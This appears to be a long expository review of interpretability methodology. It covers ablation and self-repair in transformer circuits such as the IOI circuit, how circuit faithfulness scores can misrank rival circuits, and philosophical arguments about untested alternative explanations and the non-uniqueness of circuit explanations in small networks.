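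Hu and colleagues describe a subtler case in mice. Both halves of a motor planning area hold activity that predicts the animal's next movement. When researchers briefly silenced one half, its activity soon returned to the pattern for the planned movement, but when they silenced both, the activity did not recover in time. Each half can apparently hold the plan and restore it in the other, which researchers could not have learned from either experiment alone.

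The IOI circuit behaves much like the "either" network, since disabling the three main name movers hardly changes the output. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed them together with the eight backup name movers, and the damage was 1.9 times the sum of the separate effects.

They also proved that a backup can be undetectable in the intact network. In an invented example, a main component outputs 1, and its backup outputs the larger of 0 and 0.5 minus the main component's output. The backup therefore outputs 0, even if the main component's output changes slightly. A useless component that always outputs 0 would give the same results in every test of single components in the intact network. But if the main component's output falls to 0, the backup outputs 0.5, while the useless component still outputs 0.

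Gong and colleagues therefore ranked heads by how much the effect of ablating them grew after the main name movers were removed. A randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact network. The figure fell to about 40% when they instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, so the result depended on which heads were removed. Someone must first choose what to remove, so the method can find backups for a known component but can't show that an apparently useless component isn't a backup for something else.

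### Self-repair

Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair, or the "hydra effect", after the monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off. The second name comes from *The Hydra Effect*, a 2023 Google DeepMind study that ablated whole attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter model while it completed factual sentences, such as ones about which sport an athlete plays.

They compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the logit of the predicted word. The total effect is how much that logit changes when researchers ablate the layer and let later layers respond. On most prompts the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though ablation also deprives later layers of their input, which should make the total effect at least as large. After the ablation, a later attention layer often contributed more to the logit,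 and late MLPs, which normally lower it, lowered it less. For the middle layers, where the response was strongest, these changes made up for about 70% of the ablated layer's lost contribution.

Wang and colleagues suggested that backup heads come from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so encourages redundancy. The model in *The Hydra Effect* was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation.

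A toy model in the same study shows that an ablation can have no effect for two different reasons. Suppose a component adds x to the output. If a later component always cancels whatever the first one adds, the output is 0 with or without the first component, which therefore contributes nothing overall. If the later component instead adds x only when the first is missing, the output is x either way, even though the first component produces all of it in the intact network.

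Rushing and Nanda looked for self-repair after ablating single heads in several families of models, using ordinary text. Self-repair was widespread but incomplete and erratic. It varied greatly from token to token for the same head, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

Some apparent self-repair comes from layer normalisation, without any other component compensating for the ablated head. Before a transformer calculates its logits, layer normalisation divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division scales up everything that remains. If a head contributes 0.5 to a logit of 10, ablating it leaves 9.5. If normalisation then enlarges everything by 2%, the logit becomes 9.69, and the head seems to have contributed only 0.31. Rushing and Nanda estimate, with many caveats, that this effect offsets around 30%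 of a head's direct effect on average. For one head in Pythia-160M, they looked at the tokens where it contributed most. Normalisation scaled up the remaining stream on 91% of these tokens under resampling ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation.

They also found neurons that normally cancel part of a head's output. If a head adds x to a logit and a neuron subtracts 0.7x in response, ablating the head removes both effects, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. That is the pair's combined contribution, but it is much less than the head's own. The same thing happens in IOI. According to *Copy Suppression* (2023), the two negative name movers account for 39% of the self-repair that follows ablation of the three main name movers, because they suppress less when there is less to suppress.

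Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair has a single explanation, but Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that it does. In their account, the compensating components were pushing against the ablated one all along. In four language models, they found one or two neurons that carried just over half of the model's preference for "true" or "false" when judging a statement. They then varied these neurons' activations in steps instead of deleting the neurons. On their scale, a dose of +1 is the neuron's normal activation, −1 is its activation on a matching statement with the opposite answer, and 0 is halfway between the two.

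The contributions of 68 of the 81 later components tested changed roughly linearly with the dose, whereas a dormant spare should do nothing until the dose falls far enough and then switch on. Of those 68, 52 worked against the main neurons. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the response at two doses in between, with a typical error of 9% of each component's range.

The scale also shows why the replacement value matters so much. Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on the matching false one:

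| Replacement | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
|---|---|---|
| None | +1 | +1 |
| Average of the two (4) | 0 | 0 |
| Activation from the other statement | −1 | −1 |
| Zero | −2 | +2 |

Only setting the neuron to its average removes the information. Zero ablation gives both the true and the false statement a stronger "false" signal than a real false statement would normally produce. A researcher who thought zeroing had deleted the information would misread both results.

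The straight lines are good evidence against a switch in most of the components that Ahmad and colleagues tested. But they chose those components because they write words related to truth and falsity, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. In the IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test fitted the pattern. The other three leave open the possibility of more ordinary spares.

This disagreement affects what counts as a wrong explanation. A circuit that omits the compensating heads misdescribes the intact network if those heads counteract the main ones all the time, but if they are dormant, it may be wrong only about what happens after an ablation. The claim that three name movers do most of the copying in IOI could still be true of the network in normal use, even when ablating them hardly changes the output.

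Rushing and Nanda think the search for circuits can still work despite self-repair. Components differ enormously in importance, so the most important ones usually remain detectable even if self-repair restores much of their effect. They worry more about borderline components, and about narrow sets of prompts on which self-repair may be complete.

### Keeping a circuit and ablating the rest

Ablating everything outside a circuit avoids some of these problems, because backups outside the circuit can't compensate. Bayat Makou and colleagues treat this as a test of sufficiency, and test necessity by keeping only what lies outside the circuit and checking that the model fails. Both results are specific to the ablation method used, and many other methods exist.

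Miller and colleagues listed six choices that researchers have to make:

| Choice | Some of the options |
|---|---|
| How finely to divide the network | heads and MLPs, neurons, learned features |
| What to ablate | components, connections, whole paths from input to output |
| Replacement value | zero, an average, another input's activation, noise |
| Where to ablate | at every token, at specific tokens |
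| Direction | destroy information in a normal run, restore it in a corrupted run |
| Which part to change | the circuit, everything else |

In a comparison of seven earlier studies, no two had made the same choices in their ablation tests. For example, Wang and colleagues described the IOI circuit in terms of connections but tested it by ablating whole heads. Ablating a head affects everything downstream of it, not only the component at the other end of one connection.

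The direction of the test can matter just as much. To test whether a circuit can do the task alone, a researcher might run the model on a corrupted prompt and restore the circuit's normal activations, or run it on a normal prompt and ablate everything else. In the first test, the restored activations can also influence the output through connections outside the circuit, so an incomplete circuit may pass. Miller and colleagues concluded that the ablation partly determines which task a circuit has to perform.

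Later results support them. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) tested its circuits by replacing signals from outside them with those from a corrupted prompt. With mean ablation instead, its docstring circuits in two models scored 0.00, while the one in a third model still scored 0.92. The paper suggests that circuits may become more sensitive to the method as more of the network is missing.

Researchers sometimes accept a weaker test for practical reasons. Gao and colleagues used mean ablation to validate circuits in their sparse models, although they found even one condition of causal scrubbing much harder to satisfy. They acknowledge that mean ablation can push a model outside its usual range and remove variation that it needs. They defend it because they think it loses little faithfulness and gives much more complete circuits than patching.

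### Choosing between two circuits

A score that depends on the method could still be useful if it ranked rival circuits correctly. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* with pairs of equal-sized circuits. They measured faithfulness by how close each circuit's output probabilities were to the full model's on 100 prompts. They then judged which circuit was better by counting how often each gave the same answer as the full model on another 100 prompts, with resampling ablation outside the circuit. For the greater-than task, they instead counted how often each circuit gave a valid year. They called a pair misranked if the worse circuit had the higher faithfulness.

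In one experiment, researchers took published circuits for four tasks and replaced anywhere from a single part to three quarters of the circuit with parts from elsewhere in the network. They used no search method, so any misranking had to come from the evaluation. The table gives the share of misranked pairs among the edited circuits.

| Task | Resampling | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
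| IOI | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Greater-than | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Docstring | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Acronyms | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |

For greater-than, the faithfulness score under zero ablation ranked pairs of circuits worse than a coin toss, which would misrank at most half of them. In the misranked pairs, the circuit with the higher score gave a valid year 25.5 percentage points less often, on average, than the other circuit.

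Geng and colleagues repeated the experiment on ten small models with known mechanisms. In one, the known mechanism matched the full model's answers 99.9% of the time. Zero ablation misranked 71.7% of the comparisons between this mechanism and edited versions of it, and in those the higher-scoring circuit agreed with the model 61 percentage points less often on average.

The problem also affects circuits that people would actually find. Geng and colleagues ran four automated search methods 30 times on each task and compared the circuits that each method produced. These are the results for the four language-model tasks, with resampling used throughout:

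| Search method | Misranked pairs | Average loss from choosing the worse circuit |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.8 points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.1 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.9 points |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 2.0 points |

EAP and EAP-IG use gradients to estimate how much each connection matters, ACDC removes connections one by one, and Edge-SP learns which ones to keep. Changing the faithfulness measure made little difference to the misranking rate, which over all four methods was 18.0% for output probabilities, 16.4% for the logit difference and 17.6% for a difference in probabilities.

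These rates sound worse than they are, because the losses are small. In three of the four tasks, each circuit's quality is measured on 300 answers (100 prompts, each with three sets of replacement activations). One changed answer moves the score by a third of a point, so some pairs may have been in the "wrong" order by chance, but chance can't explain the losses of 25 or 60 points under zero ablation.

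Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to what they call context distortion. The components inside a circuit still compute normally, but some of their inputs come from replacement values. A circuit may score well because those values don't disrupt it much, even if it is worse at reproducing the model's behaviour.

To test this, they picked 100 misranked pairs that differed in quality by at least half a point and were also misranked on new prompts. They then restored some of the full model's original signals at connections outside the circuits. For 96 of the 100 pairs, they found a set of signals that reversed the order, and the same set worked on new prompts. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the available groups of connections was enough.

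This shows that the order often depends on a few outside signals, but 96 out of 100 overstates the evidence. The researchers tried up to 50 random sets of signals per pair and counted the pair as repaired if any set worked. If each set had an even chance of reversing the order, at least one of ten would succeed 99.9% of the time. It would help to know how often the same search reverses rankings that were already right. Geng and colleagues caution that the restored signals may give a circuit information it couldn't have computed, so they don't propose restoration as a new way to score circuits.

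A more basic limitation is that Geng and colleagues also use an ablation test to judge circuit quality. They count a circuit as better if its answers are closer to the full model's when resampling supplies the signals from outside the circuit. The 53.4% for greater-than therefore shows that zero ablation and resampling rate circuits differently, but doesn't by itself prove that resampling is right. The models with known mechanisms give some reason to trust resampling, because the true circuits tested this way agreed with the full model on at least 97% of answers. For IOI, there is no known true circuit to check against. Geng and colleagues also acknowledge that a circuit can match the full model's answers without being the mechanism.

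### Whether a circuit makes the same mistakes

Checking whether a circuit reproduces the model's errors also distinguishes a circuit that describes the model from one that merely does the task. The 26-head IOI circuit reproduced only 15.2% of the model's errors, despite its faithfulness score of 0.956 under mean ablation. Such a gap is easy to miss because errors are rare. Zhang and colleagues counted 884 in 100,000 test prompts, so a circuit that always chose the right name would agree with the model 99.1% of the time without reproducing any of its errors.

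Circuits from three automated methods matched at least 97% of the model's right answers but only 11.4% to 41.7% of its errors. The objective in all three methods was to match the model's full output probabilities, which does not itself favor right answers.

Circuits reproduced errors less often than right answers even when errors were weighted more heavily or were more common, which is evidence against the objection that errors were too rare for a search to take into account. When Zhang and colleagues repeated an ACDC search with half of the total weight on errors, error reproduction rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, but agreement on right answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. In a search using science questions that Gemma-2 often got wrong, 38% of the examples were errors. A circuit with 1% of the connections preserved 80.3% of the right answers but only 54.4% of the wrong ones.

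A better objection is that most errors are near-ties. When the model barely prefers the wrong name, even a small inaccuracy in the circuit can change the answer, which would be only a minor fault. Zhang and colleagues tested this by pairing each error with a correct answer that the model had given by a similarly small margin. On the matched IOI prompts, the circuit reproduced 94.9% of the correct answers and 14.8% of the errors. Matching reduced the gap only from 84.3 to 80.1 percentage points.

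The objection is stronger in other cases. For the same circuit under resampling, matching reduced the gap from 50.5 to 31.3 points. For one Llama circuit on science questions, matching reduced agreement on right answers from 80.0% to 46.7%, below the 54.9% agreement on errors, so small margins could account for the whole gap there.

Zhang and colleagues then looked for the missing parts of the IOI circuit. They searched through 3,574 possible additions, each consisting of a head at a particular position, and kept 63. On 26,000 held-out prompts, these raised error reproduction from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on right answers fell by only 0.41 points. (It fell by 0.85 points on a further set of 5,200 prompts, which was more than the half-point the researchers had been willing to accept.)

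This improvement might have a trivial explanation too. The errors all consist of choosing the repeated name, so anything that nudges the circuit towards that name will reproduce some of them. The researchers added a constant to that name's logit, large enough to turn as many right answers wrong as the 63 additions did. This shift reproduced 20.4% of the errors. Random additions of a similar kind reproduced 17% to 41%, still far below 75.1%.

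The constant shift did defeat another proposed remedy, which replaced the ablated activations with values taken from prompts that the model gets wrong. That remedy had also improved error reproduction, but the shift did at least as well, with about the same drawbacks.

The 63 added heads led the circuit to reproduce 137 more errors, mostly by working through heads that were already in it. When Zhang and colleagues passed only the resulting change in the S-inhibition heads' output to the original circuit's name movers, the circuit made 120 of those errors. Part of the change came from the object in the sentence. When the researchers gave the added heads information from "gave a snack to" instead of, say, "gave a bone to", the circuit again answered correctly on 107 of the 137 prompts.

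So the published heads could produce most of these errors once they received the right input. The low error score is good evidence that the account of the circuit's inputs is incomplete, but much weaker evidence that Wang and colleagues were wrong about what the heads do. Zhang and colleagues regard error reproduction as a necessary test of a circuit, but they don't think passing it would prove that the circuit is the model's mechanism.

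### When the test picks the winner

Context distortion can make a shortcut lose to the favoured explanation even when the shortcut is right. Suppose a rival circuit contains a head whose activation is between 2 and 4 when the first name is the answer, and between 0 and 2 otherwise. A component outside the circuit always subtracts 2, so later layers only have to check whether the result is positive. The favoured circuit doesn't need that component, but it is a less accurate description of the network. With invented accuracies, the two tests might come out like this:

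| Ablation outside the circuit | Rival circuit | Favoured circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 50% | 85% |
| Mean | 98% | 85% |

Zero ablation removes the constant −2, so the rival circuit always picks the first name. Mean ablation keeps the constant because it is the same on every prompt. A study that used only zero ablation would report that the rival failed by 35 points, and the residual would seem to support the wrong circuit.

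The favoured circuit often has another advantage, because researchers found it with a search that used the same kind of ablation as the final test. The search discards circuits that perform badly under that ablation, but a rival written down as a baseline has not been selected this way. It would be fairer to search for the best version of each explanation with the same method, then compare them under an ablation that neither search used.

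A simple first check is to repeat the comparison with a different replacement value. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), for example, reports its main experiments under both zero and mean ablation. If the two circuits change rank, the original defeat probably resulted from the intervention. If they keep the same rank, the defeat is more credible, but both ablations may still remove something the rival circuit depends on.

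Researchers could also measure the rate of false defeats directly. They would build small networks in which the shortcut is the actual mechanism, apply the planned ablation test and count how often it wrongly rejects the shortcut. The misranking rates that Geng and colleagues report can't replace this measurement, because they depend on which circuits were compared. A rate from small artificial networks might not carry over to a large language model, but it would at least reveal a test that regularly rejects correct explanations.

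## Alternatives that nobody has tested

Ruling out a shortcut, even with a perfectly reliable ablation test, usually doesn't make the favoured explanation more likely relative to the explanations nobody has tested. Researchers therefore need evidence against those untested explanations too. A failed search for them may provide some, because if capable people have looked hard for another explanation and found none, there may not be one.

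### The no-alternatives argument

For decades before experiments found the Higgs boson in 2012, particle physicists trusted the Higgs mechanism, a theory of how particles acquire mass. Part of their reason was that nobody had come up with another mechanism that fitted the data. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, asked whether a failed search like this can be evidence for a theory, and proved that it can. Their model has four variables:

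- T: the theory is empirically adequate, which means that it agrees with all past and future observations.
- Y: the number of alternatives that meet the same theoretical constraints, fit the existing data and make different predictions about some future experiments.
- D: how hard it is to find an alternative, given the problem, the scientists' cleverness and their resources.
- N: scientists have looked for an alternative and not found one.

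A theory about particles doesn't predict what physicists will fail to think of, so N is connected to T only indirectly, through Y, the number of alternatives. If there are few alternatives, a search for one is more likely to fail, and the theory scientists already have is more likely to be right.

The proof needs five assumptions. First, once we know the number of alternatives, Y, learning that the search failed doesn't change the probability of T. Second, the difficulty of the search is independent of Y. Third, extra alternatives never make a failed search more likely, and extra difficulty never makes it less likely. Fourth, extra alternatives never make T more likely. Fifth, Y has at least two possible values such that T and a failed search are each strictly more likely at the smaller value than at the larger.

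N supports T if P(T and N) is greater than P(T) × P(N). Dawid and colleagues showed that the difference between them is a sum of terms like this one:

d × yᵢ × yₖ × (tᵢ − tₖ) × (fᵢ − fₖ)

There is one term for each level of difficulty and each pair of numbers i and k, with i the smaller. Here d is the probability of that level of difficulty, and yᵢ is the probability that there are i alternatives. If there are i alternatives, tᵢ is the probability of T and fᵢ is the probability that the search fails. Under the assumptions, neither bracket is negative and at least one term is positive, so the failed search raises the probability of T. This holds even for someone who thinks there might be infinitely many alternatives, as long as they aren't certain of it.

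The argument depends heavily on its definitions. Theories that make the same predictions count as one theory, and so do theories that differ only in a detail such as the value of a parameter. Dawid and colleagues also argue that a theory is empirically adequate, not that it is true, because anyone can invent endless rivals by adding parts that have no observable effect. This is harder for interpretability researchers, who want to know which mechanism a network runs, because different mechanisms can give the same answer to every prompt. The argument suits them best if "observations" include the results of interventions inside the network.

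### How much a failed search is worth

The theorem guarantees an increase, but the increase may be small. Dawid and colleagues point out that a failed search also supports the hypothesis that the problem is too hard for current science, and may support that hypothesis more than the theory.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a circuit explanation has either no alternatives (probability 0.2) or four (probability 0.8). The explanation is certainly right if it has no alternatives and has a one in five chance of being right if it has four, so its probability before researchers search for alternatives is 0.36. The search is equally likely to be easy or hard. If the four alternatives exist, researchers miss all of them 10% of the time in an easy search and 90% of the time in a hard one.

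| What we know about the search | Probability that the explanation is right after the search fails |
|---|---|
| It was easy | 0.77 |
| It was hard | 0.37 |
| Nothing | 0.47 |

In the last row, the probability that the search was hard rises from 0.50 to 0.77, a bigger change than in the probability of the explanation. A failed search is strong evidence for the explanation if we know that it would probably have found an alternative had one existed, and almost no evidence if we know that it wouldn't have.

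Dellsén, in *Realism and the Absence of Rivals*, gives a formula that isolates the two quantities involved. Let a be the probability, before the search, that no rival exists, and s the probability that the search would find a rival if there were one. After a failed search,

P(no rival) = 1 ÷ (1 + (1 − s) × (1/a − 1))

| Chance of finding an existing rival (s) | If a = 0.2 | If a = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
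| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| 0.9 | 0.71 | 0.17 |
| 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.67 |

Someone who starts out nearly sure that rivals exist needs an extremely thorough search to change their mind.

Menon (2018), in *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument*, objects that the formal argument cannot guarantee more than negligible support and is therefore useless for Dawid's purpose. Dawid (2021), in *Does the No Alternatives Argument need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, takes this to mean that the argument requires implausibly tuned prior probabilities for the number of alternatives. He replies that the priors he needs are plausible in a successful research field. This is a fair answer for particle physics, but it means the argument gets most of its strength from the field's history, so a young field can't use it in the same way.

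### The best of a bad lot

According to *No alternative to proliferation* (2017), cautious scientists rarely argue that a theory is likely to be true because it has no alternatives. They more often make the weaker claim that it is the best theory available. Mechanistic studies usually make this weaker claim too when they compare a circuit with a few baselines.

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen's "bad lot" objection challenges the inference that the best available explanation is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) explains that the best explanation on a list may only be the best of a bad lot, unless we have some special talent for putting the true one on the list. In *A Defence of van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference* (1997), Ladyman, Douven and colleagues, including van Fraassen, add that it wouldn't help even if the best of all possible explanations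 were always true, because we can only choose among the explanations we have come up with.

Adding "none of the above" to the list ensures that it contains the truth, but according to the Encyclopedia, this option is too vague to judge as an explanation. The statisticians' "something else" had the same problem.

Another reply is to infer only that the winning explanation is closer to the truth than the other candidates. That is reasonable when comparing the 26-head IOI circuit with "copy the first name", but it is a much weaker conclusion than "this is how GPT-2 small does the task". Davey (2024), in *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations*, keeps the stronger conclusion but requires researchers to have justified beliefs about all the easily available explanations before they infer the best one. The inference then comes fairly late in an inquiry. A study that has compared its circuit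 only with random circuits has not reached that stage, because it has not tested easily available explanations such as "boost the name seen once".

In *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection*, Dellsén calls replies like these revisionary, because those who give them admit that the inference needs repair. Defenders of the inference who give reactionary replies argue instead that the objection is fallacious, incoherent or misguided. The revisionary replies look better for neural networks, where researchers often consider only two or three candidate explanations.

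The philosopher Kyle Stanford turned the worry into a historical argument. As Dellsén describes it, scientists have repeatedly failed to think of rival theories that the evidence of their day supported equally well, so today's theories probably have such rivals too. These rivals are theories that working scientists would take seriously, not skeptical scenarios about evil demons. *Cosmological Inflation and Meta-Empirical Theory Assessment* (2023) treats such unconceived alternatives as the obvious weak point of the no-alternatives argument.

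Dellsén accepts that some theories have unconceived rivals, but he thinks the risk depends on how long scientists have accepted a theory and how their community is organised. By this standard, a circuit that one team published last month is at greater risk than the IOI circuit, which many groups have worked on since 2022. But Franco and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues have found alternatives even to the IOI circuit, the most closely studied in the field.

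### Why a record of success matters

If nobody has found an alternative to a theory, scientists may not have been diligent or clever enough. Dawid concedes that the failed search alone cannot rule this out, so he proposes looking at similar theories in the same field. If physicists had also found no alternatives to those theories, and the theories mostly succeeded when tested, a shortage of alternatives would explain that success, but a lack of cleverness would not.

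The failed search helps in return by narrowing the comparison to past theories for which people also looked for alternatives and found none. Dawid adds a third kind of support, which arises when a theory built for one problem unexpectedly solves others. He thinks the three together can justify substantial trust, but that none has been shown to do so alone. Even together, they have never conclusively settled a scientific question.

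A method of reasoning with a good record can still give a wrong answer. In the 1840s, Urbain Leverrier explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus by proposing an unseen planet, and astronomers soon found Neptune. Mercury's orbit presented a case that was similar in every way he could check, so he used the same reasoning and proposed Vulcan, a planet that does not exist.

Interpretability has hardly any record of how often explanations that survive a search for rivals turn out to be correct. To build one, researchers would need explanations that had survived such a search and an independent way to learn the true mechanism. Networks compiled from programs have known mechanisms, but nobody knows how similar these networks are to trained language models.

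### Swapping values to test an algorithm

The other quantity in Dellsén's formula, the prior probability that no rival exists, is easier to study. In a small enough network, researchers can list every candidate explanation and count how many pass the test. The count depends on the test used, and one of the strictest tests in use comes from causal abstraction.

In this approach, an algorithm explains a network if each variable in the algorithm corresponds to some part of the network, and changing the variable has the same effect as changing its counterpart. XOR, which gives 1 if two bits differ, is a convenient example. One algorithm for it computes "at least one input is 1" (OR) and "the inputs are not both 1" (NAND), then checks that both hold. Suppose someone claims that a certain neuron stores the OR value. They can test this with an interchange intervention:

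1. Run the network on a source input, say 10, and record the neuron's activation. In the algorithm, OR is 1.
2. Run the network on a base input, say 00, but replace the neuron's activation with the recorded one.
3. Make the same swap in the algorithm. For 00, OR is normally 0 and NAND is 1. With OR changed to 1, the algorithm's output changes from 0 to 1.
4. Check whether the network's output also changes to 1.

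Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree. With two input bits, there are four possible inputs, and so 16 pairs of base and source. An accuracy of 1 means the network and the algorithm agree on all 16 pairs.

Unlike causal scrubbing, interchange interventions also insert values that should change the output, and test whether it changes as the explanation predicts. In principle, this makes them a better source of predictions that distinguish between competing explanations.

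### Every explanation of a tiny network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether only one explanation meets such criteria. They trained small MLPs on logic functions such as XOR and searched exhaustively for explanations in two ways. They first looked for parts of the network that could do the task alone and then interpreted them, which is the circuit-first approach. In the algorithm-first approach, they started with an algorithm and looked for parts of the network that might be running it.

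Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR perfectly. The explanation was not unique at any of the four stages:

| Question | Standard | Number that met it |
|---|---|---|
| Which circuit? | Gives the right answer on every input with the rest of the network removed | 85 circuits |
| Which reading of the circuit? | Assigns each neuron a logic gate that fits its activations | 536 readings per circuit on average |
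| Which algorithm? | Interchange intervention accuracy of 1 | Both of the two algorithms tried |
| Which place in the network? | The same | 159 mappings for the two algorithms |

Altogether, this network of six hidden neurons has 45,702 explanations that pass.

Méloux and colleagues then repeated the experiment under other conditions:

| Change | Algorithm-first | Circuit-first |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers widened from 2 to 5 neurons | Median rises from 8 to 3,700 mappings | Median rises from 38 to 910,000 readings |
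| Several logic functions learned at once | Fewer mappings, up to four functions | Fewer readings, up to four functions |
| Noise added to training inputs | No significant change | Circuits fall from 52 to 29, but readings rise from 107,000 to 285,000 |
| Training continued to a very low error | Slightly fewer algorithms | Little change |

In the experiment on width, fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one circuit reading. The circuit figures are underestimates because the researchers searched only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network. They also found several explanations in untrained networks that happened to compute a logic function, so training does not create the surplus of explanations.

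### What the rivals disagree about

Many of these explanations differ less than the totals suggest. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 readings of one circuit from another XOR network. One neuron in the circuit counts as NAND if the cut-off between reading its activation as 0 or 1 is just below zero, and as NOR ("neither input is 1") if the cut-off is 0.32. Both readings work because the activation falls in steps as the number of 1s in the input rises from zero to two. If variables could take more than two values, the single reading that the neuron counts the 1s could replace both.

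Some readings differ only in situations that never arise. For example, one reading is that a later neuron computes "NAND or NOR", and another is that it just copies NAND. These would differ only if NOR held without NAND, which is impossible because when neither input is 1, the inputs are not both 1.

An intervention could distinguish these explanations by combining the NAND neuron's activation on input 11 with the NOR neuron's activation on input 00, then measuring how the later neuron responds. No ordinary input produces this combination. But Méloux and colleagues checked circuit readings only against activations on ordinary inputs, so more than 99% of the 45,702 explanations have passed only that weaker test.

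The algorithm-first results for the same network also contain fewer distinct explanations than they first appear to. Of 56 formulas for XOR, four fitted the network, in 12 places altogether. Two of the four, "at least one and not both" and "not (both or neither)", are the same calculation with the labels 0 and 1 swapped inside it. The other two add an unnecessary check that at least one input is 1. The remaining differences are mostly in location, because two neurons carry nearly the same signal and either can serve as OR.

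Most of these would not count as separate theories under the definitions in the no-alternatives argument. Whether they matter depends on what the explanation is for. Any of the four formulas is enough for someone who wants to know roughly how the network computes XOR, but someone who wants to disable the OR signal needs to know that there are two copies of it. Researchers who say "the circuit" usually mean to identify its components, which are ambiguous in the tiny networks.

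Méloux and colleagues doubt that choosing the simplest explanation would solve the problem, since one extra node is a weak reason to reject an entirely different explanation. They suggest that researchers either judge an explanation by a stated practical purpose or adopt stricter criteria, such as having to justify every component they leave out.

### When the mapping does the work

A weakness of interchange interventions is that, in large networks, they rely on an alignment map that researchers train to make the accuracy as high as possible. The map translates activations into the algorithm's variables and back. In a tiny network it may simply match one neuron to OR, but in a language model many neurons may store a variable together, so researchers train the map instead.

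Sutter and colleagues (2025) showed that sufficiently flexible maps can fit algorithms even to random networks. A swap uses the map to translate the base activation into variables, replaces one of them with its value from the source, and translates the result back into an activation, from which the later layers produce an answer. If the map can take any shape, training can make each swap end at an activation from which the later layers give the required answer. The network then only has to give different inputs different activations and be able to produce each answer from some activation, so the algorithm is in the map.

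Powerful probes have the same problem. Restricting the map, for example to linear translations, makes a high score harder to get, but the result then depends on the assumption that networks store variables in that form. At a minimum, researchers should fit the same kind of map to random networks and to algorithms they believe are wrong, and report those scores next to the score for the favoured algorithm.

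An earlier dispute showed that even simple maps can mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is this the subspace you are looking for?*, warned that patching one direction in activation space can switch on a dormant pathway, which plays no part in the network's normal operation. Here is an invented example with three neurons and an input of either +1 or −1:

- Neuron A stores the input, but nothing reads it.
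- Neuron B is always 0.
- Neuron C stores the input.
- The output is 2B + C, which normally equals C and therefore the input.

Suppose a researcher patches the direction A + B and leaves A − B and C unchanged. On the base input −1, A + B and A − B are both −1. On the source input +1, A + B is +1. After the patch, A + B is +1 and A − B is still −1, so A is 0 and B is 1. The output is 2 × 1 − 1 = +1, the same as the source input would give.

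The network uses only C. But the patch gives complete control over the output, so the researcher might conclude that the network stores its input in A + B and uses it from there. The patch took information from a neuron that the rest of the network doesn't use and put it into one that is normally silent.

Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that explanations found this way still predict and control the network's behaviour. Méloux and colleagues think that stating the aim of the explanation settles the disagreement. That seems right if the aim is control. But successful control is not enough to show which of two mechanisms the network normally uses, because the wrong explanation in the example also gives perfect control.

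### From logic functions to language models

The counts from these tiny networks do not apply directly to GPT-2. XOR has only four inputs, so a circuit that produced random bits would get all four right one time in 16, and some of the matches could be coincidences. On 100 evenly balanced IOI prompts, the chance of getting every one right at random would be about 1 in 10³⁰. Language models also learn many tasks at once, and in the small networks the number of explanations fell as the number of tasks rose, at least up to four tasks.

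Ties are also rarer in language models. In the XOR network, tens of thousands of explanations have a perfect score. Explanations of real models are imperfect, and their scores usually differ at least slightly. But a small difference may reflect the ablation method rather than the quality of the explanation, as the misranked circuits in earlier experiments show.

There are other reasons to suspect that more rival explanations exist. Wider networks had far more explanations than narrow ones. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which can form more than 10²⁸ sets of 26, and no search covers more than a tiny fraction of them. Large models also contain a lot of redundancy, such as the backup name movers. Bayat Makou and colleagues found their 15 copying circuits per model without trying to list every circuit that would work.

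Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. They could not enumerate all its circuits, so they separated the last few small layers and found 3,209 valid circuits there. Each can be joined to all the earlier layers to form a valid circuit for the full network, which therefore has at least 3,209 too. This shows that size alone doesn't remove the ambiguity. It is weaker evidence about networks with realistic layers, because the part they searched was about as small as the XOR networks.

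They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why. That burden of proof is reasonable for claims about exact circuits. A researcher who finds one good circuit in a language model should assume that others exist until a search suggests otherwise. The tiny networks give much less reason to doubt broader claims, such as "the model detects the repeated name", because most of their rival explanations agreed at that level.

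### Telling rival mechanisms apart

Testing on more varied inputs can reduce the number of rivals. Two circuits that agree on 00, 01, 10 and 11 may disagree on 0.4 and 0.9, and the one that matches the full network there is arguably preferable. But training on clean bits leaves the network's behaviour at 0.4 largely to chance, and one circuit may match it better at 0.4 while the other does better at 10. More inputs can eliminate a circuit that clearly diverges from the network, but they don't necessarily identify a single best circuit.

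In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) ask whether two models use the same algorithm, whatever it is, which may be an easier question to answer. They make variants of each model by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave the algorithm unchanged, and then compare internal activations. If the two models use different algorithms, each should resemble its own variants more than it resembles the other model. If they use the same one, each should resemble its own variants more only about half the time. Their congruity score is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second.

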